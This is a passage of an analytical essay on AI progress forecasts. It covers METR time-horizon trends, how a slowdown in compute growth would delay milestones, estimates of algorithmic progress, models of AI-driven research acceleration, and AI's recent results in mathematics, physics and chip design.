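Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation. If s is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute among models trained with the same methods, and the slope should be the same for different methods. They compared two families of models that each come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores, and they tested Llama on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

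A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well, explaining 90.6% of the variation that remained after the researchers allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level (R² = 0.906). The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, leaving the larger models with too little data for their size. The researchers therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training error, which raised R² to 0.949.

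Two families are a small sample, and some flattening remained. When the researchers let s fall as compute grows, the fit improved to 0.972 and the delays from a slowdown got much longer, going from two years to seven for week-long tasks. Both families also date from 2024, before the heavy use of reinforcement learning. Because methods are the same within each family, the test can't show whether better methods depend on compute, which is the more controversial half of the model.

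### OpenAI's plan and the cost of reliability

Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute since 2018 from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. For the years to 2030, they used the company's spending forecasts, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate, and that growth after 2030 would stay at the rate planned for 2029–2030. In this forecast, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and then slows.

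If compute grows more slowly, the 50% time horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, a delay of four years. For the 80% time horizon, the delay is seven years. This delay is longer because the 80% time horizon is always shorter than the 50% one, so it is further from one month when the slowdown begins.

A simplified example gives the same delays. Suppose the growth rate of compute falls to a quarter of its old value at the start of 2028, so progress that used to take one month takes four.

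- On the old trend, the 50% time horizon would have reached one month 16 months into the slowdown. It now takes 64 months, so it arrives four years late.
- The 80% time horizon would have arrived a year after that, or 28 months into the slowdown. It now takes 112 months and arrives seven years late.

The one-year gap between the two comes from *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post that extends METR's long-run trend. On the faster trend since 2024, the gap is only a few months. The example also shows why a slowdown pushes back forecasts of harder tasks more. A milestone reached before 2028 isn't delayed, but each year of progress needed after that date adds three years of delay.

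### What has changed since the forecast

Time horizons have grown faster than the model predicted. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with a larger set of tasks, and the result depended partly on the choice of tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time, old set of 170 tasks | Doubling time, new set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
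| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both sets show faster growth in recent years, but the new tasks account for about 20 days of the difference since 2024. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper.

Some of the recent speed may also reflect the easy stretch of the scale that Fithian found, between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Leading models crossed it in about two years, from GPT-4, with a time horizon of under 4 minutes, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had reached an hour by early 2025. A trend line that starts inside this stretch will overstate later progress. But the doubling time was still about four months in November 2026, long after leading models had passed that range.

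This faster growth brings the dates forward. METR's measurements of the 50% time horizon reached about 16 hours in the spring of 2026. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach a month of work (167 hours) in mid-2027, before the assumed slowdown. If it doubled every seven months, the old rate, it would reach about 128 hours by the start of 2028. Compute would then grow at a quarter of its old rate, and the horizon would reach a month of work by the end of that year. Both dates are well before 2033.

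The faster growth is also evidence against the model. If the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, shortening its doubling time from seven months to four requires compute growth to rise from fourfold to about elevenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year, so either s has risen or something besides compute has been improving AI models.

In May, METR warned that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable, and the longest horizons have passed that point. People had been timed on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set, and the times for the rest were estimates. Newsroom America says that METR's November update added much longer tasks. These measurement problems make the forecast less certain, but don't clearly move it in either direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026)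 calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

An error by a factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings. It moves a forecast by about five months if the time horizon doubles every four months, but by almost three years if a slowdown has lengthened the doubling time to 28 months.

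OpenAI's reported plans for computing have also grown since September 2025, which again makes the forecast dates earlier. In the model, doubling the planned compute makes the time horizon about 1.85 times as long. If the time horizon doubles every 28 months, that moves the dates up by about two years. But OpenAI will have the extra compute only if it can pay for it and its suppliers can build it, so the larger plans deserve less weight than the measured time horizons.

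A slowdown could still greatly delay the forecast for real work. Naam's October figure for OpenAI's internal tasks, about 16 minutes at 80% reliability, would have to double 9.3 times to reach a month. Even at one doubling every four months, that would take until late 2029. If growth fell to a quarter of that rate at the start of 2028, it would take until about 2035. The slowdown would therefore delay this forecast by more than five years, though it hardly affects the benchmark forecast.

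### How fast methods improve

How much a slowdown in compute growth delays AI depends partly on how fast methods improve on their own. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year by a factor of anywhere from less than 2 to 60, depending on the estimate.

The most widely used figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the rate from a common scale that combines many benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it by subtracting the contribution of training compute from the total growth in the time horizon.

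MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* used a simpler method. For each level of performance, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with record-low training compute. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* instead looked at record times in NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model quickly.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares most of these estimates and adds its author's own guess. The ranges below come from that source, except the one for the time horizon.

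| Source | Basis | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Contest with fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | – |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model of the first stage of training | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scale | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
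| Epoch AI | Author's guess, all stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level | 60-fold | – |

The estimates measure different things. The contest excludes better data, while MIRI's figure can include small models that learned from the output of larger ones. Companies also rarely publish their training compute, and a few models can distort the results. GPT-5, for example, roughly matched Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute and came out about a month later. Repeating that gain every month for a year would give an implausible 240-million-fold improvement (5¹²).

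The companies with the most compute also tend to have the best methods, so researchers using a statistical model can mistake gains from compute for gains from methods, or the reverse. Epoch AI reports that Whitfill thinks this could make the true growth rate as much as nine times slower than the 2024 study estimated. A rate of several-fold a year is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the estimates are too uncertain to support a forecast that depends on whether the rate is threefold or tenfold.

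### Whether better methods need more compute

Better methods can depend on compute in two ways. Researchers may need compute to run experiments to find out which ideas work, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. A method may also save more compute in a large training run than in a small one.

Suppose an older method's error falls in proportion to 1/C^0.05 and a newer one's in proportion to 1/C^0.06, where C is compute. Each time compute grows a thousandfold, the ratio of the compute the older method needs to the compute the newer one needs for the same error grows about fourfold. Someone comparing successive models would record steady algorithmic progress, even though nobody had invented anything since the newer method.

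Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the measured progress may be of this kind. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that methods had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the transformer from the older LSTM design, which processes text one word at a time, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.

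The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy error level and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending both lines to the typical training run of 2023, at about 10²² FLOP, gave these gains:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
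| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | 3,360-fold |

The total improvement works out to 2.1-fold a year. The first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, and both help mainly in large training runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years.

These results rest on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the researchers extended their trend lines by about five powers of ten. They didn't test the effect of better data, and their study stops in 2023. When the researchers varied the difference in slopes by 25% either way, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the trends could change outside the measured range.

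*Algorithmic progress in language models* reached the opposite conclusion. It tested whether the slopes had changed over time and found the effect negligible. Its data cover real models of many sizes, an advantage over small experiments, but the newer models also tend to be larger, so the effects of time and scale are hard to separate. The direct experiments are better evidence that slopes can differ, but not that these differences explain 88% of progress.

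Epoch AI thinks better training data are also a large part of the explanation. Developers now filter text carefully, pay specialists to write examples, and train models on the output of other models. DistilBERT, an early example of the last method, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Progress of this kind may depend less on the size of the final training run, although someone must first train the larger model. Better data would also explain why AI kept improving in 2025 while training compute grew little.

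In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. Some of those experiments need to be large. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A company with less compute would therefore find it harder to recognize a good idea. But the amount of compute a company uses for experiments doesn't show how much progress it would lose by running fewer of them, and Cunningham and colleagues call the attempts to measure this inconclusive.

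METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence against a strict link between compute growth and progress, because it found that progress had roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the only other possible cause is faster growth in experimental compute, and the published evidence doesn't rule that out. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI helping with research, a cause that Whitfill and colleagues' model excludes.

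The following table shows how much the dispute matters, assuming that compute has been growing fourfold a year and the time horizon has been doubling every seven months.

| What drives better methods | Doubling time if compute growth halves | Doubling time if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 14 months | Keeps lengthening |
| Time alone, 1.6-fold a year | 11 months | 28 months |
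| Time alone, 3-fold a year | 10 months | 16 months |
| Time alone, 10-fold a year | 9 months | 11 months |

If methods improve independently of compute, halving compute growth lengthens each doubling by only a few months, and AI keeps improving exponentially even with a fixed supply of chips. If methods depend on compute, progress slows about twice as much. The evidence on scale and experiments makes full independence unlikely, and Anthropic's progress makes full dependence unlikely, so the outcome is probably between the first row and the others.

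### Reasoning training and longer thinking

The model's definition of compute covers training and experiments, but not the compute that AI models use to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute.

This could explain why time horizons began growing faster without a matching rise in total compute, because the reinforcement learning used to train such models took little compute to expand at first. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January estimates, estimated that time horizons had recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of the budget. A doubling time of four months is still eightfold a year, so growth in November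 2026 remained far above the older rate.

Models have also improved much faster than expected at answering without writing out their reasoning, so longer thinking isn't the whole explanation. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measured OpenAI's model under this condition. The model's 50% time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is imprecise because the model could do almost every task in the test. The test's creators had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade. Time horizons with reasoning run to many hours, but were measured on different tasks, so comparing the two figures doesn't show exactly how much the reasoning adds.

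Longer reasoning makes each answer more expensive and slower. A model with 100 billion parameters at 4 bits each can generate at most about 160 tokens a second for one user on a single B300, so a million tokens of reasoning take almost two hours. Splitting the model across several chips shortens the wait but can't remove it, because the model still generates one token at a time.

All these uses draw on the same chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. When total compute grows slowly, a company can expand one use only by cutting another. If OpenAI raised the share of its research compute spent on final training runs from 10% to 50%, those runs could be five times as large with no new chips. With Whitfill and colleagues' value for s, that would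 double the time horizon once, but running fewer experiments would later reverse about a third of the gain.

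## Whether AI that does research could offset the slowdown

Research gets harder in almost every field, and companies have kept up by adding researchers and equipment. AI could increase research effort much faster than hiring can, because a company can run copies of it on every chip it owns. By late 2026 AI was speeding up AI research, but probably not by enough for the acceleration to continue without more chips. Even with faster thinking, progress in fundamental physics and chip manufacturing would still have to wait for machines and factories.

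### When progress speeds itself up

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software and the number of chips is fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. These researchers improve the software further, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

The outcome depends on r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total research on it doubles once. In the ideas production function, r equals λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, meaning that each doubling of efficiency takes less than a doubling of total research.

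- If r is 2, cumulative research has to rise by only 41% for each doubling. The next doubling takes 1.41 times as much new research as the last one, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes 0.71 times as long.
- If r is 0.5, cumulative research has to quadruple. The next doubling takes four times as much new research as the last, and twice as many researchers need twice as long to do it.

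The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | Under 3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 31 years |

With r at 2, the formula gives infinitely efficient software after 41 months. That can't happen, because software efficiency has limits and training a model takes time, but progress could be extremely fast before it reached those limits.

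Nobody knows whether r is above or below 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Their ranges fall on both sides of 1, and they warn that the data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. Davidson and his Forethought colleague Thomas Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in 2025, with a middle value of 1.2. The earlier work on OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues relied on gives 0.95.

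Cunningham and colleagues get a value of 1 by dividing the growth rate of AI methods' efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Both roughly tripled each year. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, Epoch AI's guess for all stages of training, the same calculation would give 2.1.

### Thorstad's objections

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the most thorough philosophical case against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad is willing to assume that AI will approach human intelligence, but denies that it would then improve itself fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind.

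Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. For every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, United States regulators approved more than 40 drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that research gets harder because of the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI doesn't remove the difficulty. Even a small yearly loss of productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

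Defenders of an intelligence explosion can accept all this, because r already includes the growing difficulty of research. One of his own examples even supports their case. The research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That implies an r of about 5. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy imply an r of only 0.3, so research productivity can fall whether r is far above or far below 1.

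Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck, such as generating energy, mining materials or building factories, is enough to slow everything. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. This is a strong argument against growth without limit. But a tenfold speedup would still fit a decade of progress into a year, so it matters how much the bottleneck slows progress. Davidson and Houlden gave a 60% chance that AI research by AI would fit more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

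His argument from physical constraints relies on Moore's law, which he expected to end because of heat, cost and the size of atoms. Those constraints are real, but an explosion in software could happen on existing chips. Conventional chips could also become about 300 times more efficient before reaching their estimated limit.

Finally, he points out that exponential growth in computing has produced linear gains. In 2022 he challenged his opponents to find a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially. METR's time horizon is now the obvious candidate, though the doubts about whether its units are equal apply here too.

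Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes the arguments for an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers claimed that more intelligent designers always build proportionately better systems. His evidence was the difference between what Alan Turing and an average person could design, which is a single example from the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a model in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. The model requires each improvement to make the next one easier. Bostrom supported this by assuming that hardware and software had improved exponentially with roughly constant effort, but for chips, at least, effort had risen steeply.

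These criticisms concern machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Building AI that greatly exceeds the best humans might require only that much research.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

The condition that r exceeds 1 assumes that AI researchers can make progress without more computing for experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, a company that minimizes its costs raises its computing per researcher by σ%.

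Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs with this formula:

research effort = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the computing used for research, L is the number of human and AI researchers, and γ is the weight given to computing. Suppose γ is one half and AI increases the number of researchers 100-fold with no extra computing for experiments.

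| σ | Increase in research effort | What acceleration requires |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35-fold | r above 1 |
| 1 | 10-fold | r above 2 |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |
| 0 | None | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |

When σ is 0.5, research effort can at most double, even with a billion AI researchers. A company could still have a useful burst of progress, but the burst wouldn't sustain itself.

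Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to staff, the companies bought much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies that researchers and computing can replace each other fairly easily.

They then counted experiments instead of raw computing. Larger models need larger experiments, so the cost of an experiment near the size of the best models rose even as computing got cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

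The second estimate depends on an unverified assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on the compute used for experiments, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the result badly wrong. If experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, they used about nine times as much compute as training, not a third as much. The difference wouldn't matter if the ratio had stayed the same over the years, but nobody has shown that it did. The first estimate only partly avoids this problem because it also uses the assumed ratio, and it leaves out the increasing compute needed to test ideas in larger models.

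A better test would be to give research teams different amounts of computing and staff and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that it would be expensive. They think companies could instead ask managers how much faster research would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

Whether AI can offset the slowdown depends largely on how well it can learn from small experiments. If it can use tests on models a thousandth of the usual size to predict what will work in large ones, a company can run a thousand times as many tests on the same chips. People already do some of this with scaling laws, so AI would have to do it better than they do to further reduce the constraint of limited computing power.

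Even good ideas may need more computing to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which an AI's capability is:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose an AI system's capability equals the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of its methods and T is its training compute. If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but improving it from 100 to 1,000 changes nothing until the developer gets more chips. The finding that many past methods helped mainly in large models fits this pattern. But developers chose those methods while their compute was growing quickly. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve models of a fixed size.

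### A takeoff with a tenth of the computing

A shortage of chips could slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it. Suppose a company suddenly has only a tenth as much computing to run experiments, AI researchers and training. Its progress slows tenfold at first, but its software keeps improving, which makes up for part of the loss. However, the company now needs better software to reach any given level of capability, and the extra improvements are harder to find.

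If computing falls by a factor f, a simple version of this model gives the following slowdown once progress has settled down:

slowdown = f^((z + β)/(1 + β))

Here z is the percentage by which research effort rises when computing rises by 1%, and β again measures how quickly research gets harder. With the illustrative values z = 0.6 and β = 0.8, a tenfold cut makes progress six times slower. Progress would be four times slower if research didn't get harder at all, and almost ten times slower if research got harder extremely quickly.

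Simulations based on the AI Futures Model also give a slowdown of about sixfold, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the cut comes two years before AI can replace a company's programmers, the slowdown is about fivefold. These estimates may be too low because the model treats training as one continuous run, whereas some advances would require the company to train a new AI system from scratch with fewer chips.

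If chip performance per dollar stopped improving instead of growing 49% a year, a developer with the same budget would have 2.2 times less computing after two years than the trend implies. By the same relationship, in which a tenfold cut in computing causes a sixfold slowdown, a stage of the takeoff that would have taken one year would take about 22 months. That ten-month delay would be long by the standards of the fastest forecasts but short for almost any other technology.

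### How much research AI does now

The companies' own figures show rapid automation. Anthropic reported that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Employees it surveyed estimated that its AI, Claude, made them roughly four times as productive. Anthropic also compared its models' choices about how to continue a research project with human researchers' choices. The models released in 2025 won half of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

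Lines of code don't measure how useful the code is, and people judge their own productivity badly. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but technical workers in METR's 2026 survey still reported a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's fourfold figure is very likely too high.

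They also describe mixed results on tests of AI research. Models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, where a program can score each attempt, but solved few complex debugging problems.

To find out whether this feedback could sustain itself, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks:

1. Among past models, one more point on the index has gone with roughly 15% more effective compute.
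2. With fixed hardware, the whole 15% has to come from better software.
3. If r is 1, improving software by 15% takes about 15% more research effort.
4. Each extra point must therefore make AI research at least 15% more productive, or progress slows.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If AI made engineers four times as productive over that period, each point added about 9% to their productivity. That is below the 15% threshold, and the true figure is probably lower still, since engineers' work is only one of the inputs to research. Reaching 15% per point would have taken roughly a ninefold gain.

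The conclusion depends heavily on r. If r were 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a fourfold gain would pass it. A twofold gain, which adds 4% per point, would miss the threshold at either value of r. The gain per point also seems to be rising, because a slightly better model helps researchers more once it can do much of their work. METR (2026), in a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calculation "very loose" and says they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

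METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, which makes the forecasts of 2025 look cautious. In August of that year, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. But Anthropic's computing and staff were still growing, so the study couldn't show whether AI would keep accelerating research without that growth.

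Full automation wouldn't guarantee an explosion either. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. If r is below 1 or experiments are the bottleneck, such an AI would produce successors more and more slowly.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. If two processes each used half of a company's computing, and AI improved one until it no longer needed any, efficiency would double. The gains would then stop until AI could improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary spurts because AI is best at problems with quick, automatic scoring. They also think AI could become much better at AI research without improving as fast at other work.

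The feedback depends on real work inside AI companies, so the gap Naam found between that work and benchmarks matters here. An AI that handles tasks of about 16 minutes, his figure for OpenAI, needs frequent supervision. But METR measured how fast the models themselves were improving and found a large effect despite these weaknesses. AI can evidently save researchers a lot of time before it can take over their jobs.

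More capable AI can also speed up further progress by earning more revenue, which pays for more chips even if the chips themselves stop improving. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening, though investors who expect future returns still fund much of the spending. This feedback is slower than feedback through software research because factories and power supplies take time to build.

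### Results in mathematics and theoretical physics

AI's clearest research successes so far are in mathematics. In July 2026, an AI agent helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when functions built from polynomials can be reversed. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Woit (2026) gives an estimated cost of more than $10 million for that attempt in *AI and Chiral Fermions* and neighbouring posts on his blog.

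In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it said came from giving an unreleased model simple instructions on 4,000 open problems. Mathematicians soon reported errors in some of the proofs. Others come with a version that Lean, a proof-checking program, has accepted. Lean can confirm that each step follows from the definitions and assumptions, but somebody still has to check that those definitions and assumptions express the original problem. Woit doubts that anyone has done this carefully for hundreds of results.

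He also objects to how OpenAI works. He thinks the company collected solved problems as trophies, while mathematicians value solutions mainly for the understanding they bring. He wants AI companies to publish their prompts, training data and methods, just as experimental scientists describe their equipment, so that others can use the methods and settle who deserves credit. An advisory group of mathematicians asked the companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use.

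Anthropic's Claude calculated how six particles scatter in a simplified theory related to the one that describes quarks. Physicists calculate such results as a series of increasingly difficult corrections, and Claude reached the ninth, which the physicist Matt von Hippel had proposed as a challenge. The computing cost one to two thousand dollars. Lance Dixon, a specialist in these calculations, confirmed the answer. Woit points out that Claude apparently used known methods and that the result has no practical application.

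A second result concerns the Standard Model. Physicists can calculate the effects of the strong force by computer if they represent space and time as a grid of points. For fifty years they have lacked a consistent way to do the same for the weak force, which treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Martin Lüscher solved a simpler case in 1998. In a 123-page paper, Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, used GPT-6 Astra to extend Lüscher's method towards the weak force of the Standard Model. Craig had apparently never published in this area before, and the AI supplied much of the rigorous mathematics.

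Woit calls the paper a modest advance that is still far from a full definition of the theory. He argues that it revives an approach physicists abandoned for good reason, and that the field needs a deeper idea, which he thinks is far beyond current AI. He may be right about this approach. But he also says he knows of only three papers that had tried to extend Lüscher's work in 25 years. Physicists may therefore have dropped the approach partly because it was so laborious, and AI makes laborious ideas much easier to try.

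Woit also complains about the number of new papers in high-energy theory, which was about a third higher in the summer of 2026 than in previous years. In August it was 49% higher than a year earlier. He attributes the rise to AI but had heard of few important results. One paper drew conclusions for physics from the Jacobian counterexample less than 15 hours after the counterexample was announced, and Woit calls the paper worthless. But when he tried a recent AI agent on his own work, he found it much more capable than he had expected.

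Physicists need experiments to test a new theory of nature, unlike mathematicians, who can check a proof at a desk. If Shor is right that physics has slowed because experiments no longer separate good guesses from bad ones, AI that produces more guesses won't end the slowdown. AI could still help theorists find predictions that existing instruments can test, or overlooked patterns in data they already have.

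### Chip design, and work that has to wait

AI's record in chip design is longer, but its measured gains are smaller. In 2021 Google researchers reported in Nature that an AI had arranged the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that could take engineers months. A team at the University of California, San Diego, later found that older methods often did as well or better. Google replied that the team had not trained the AI in advance and had used too little computing power. Google has used the method in several generations of its TPU chips, but outsiders can't measure how much it contributed.

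In 2025, Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and tests programs, found a way to remove unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit planned for a TPU. It also improved the software that runs on the chips, which cut the training time of Google's language models by 1%. These gains are useful, but far smaller than the recent 49% yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar.

The table separates the parts of research that faster thinking can shorten from those that have to wait.

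| Field | What AI can speed up | What still has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI methods | Ideas, programming, analysis of results | Chips for experiments, and training runs that last months |
| Mathematics | Searching for proofs and counterexamples | People checking and understanding the results |
| Chip design | Layout, simulation, software for the chip | Manufacturing and testing, usually several months for each version |
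| Chip manufacturing | Modelling materials, finding the causes of defects | Test wafers, 12 to 18 months for machines, four to five years for a factory |
| Particle physics | Theory, detector design, analysis of data | The next large collider, in the late 2040s at the earliest |

Chip research has the most favourable r of any field in this comparison, but that value comes from decades in which companies built new factories and test equipment as they added researchers. It may not, therefore, make chip research the best place for an intelligence explosion. Even if AI did all the thinking instantly, engineers would still have to make a wafer, measure it and try again. AI could reduce the number of attempts, and it could improve designs for existing factories much sooner than it could bring a new manufacturing process into production.
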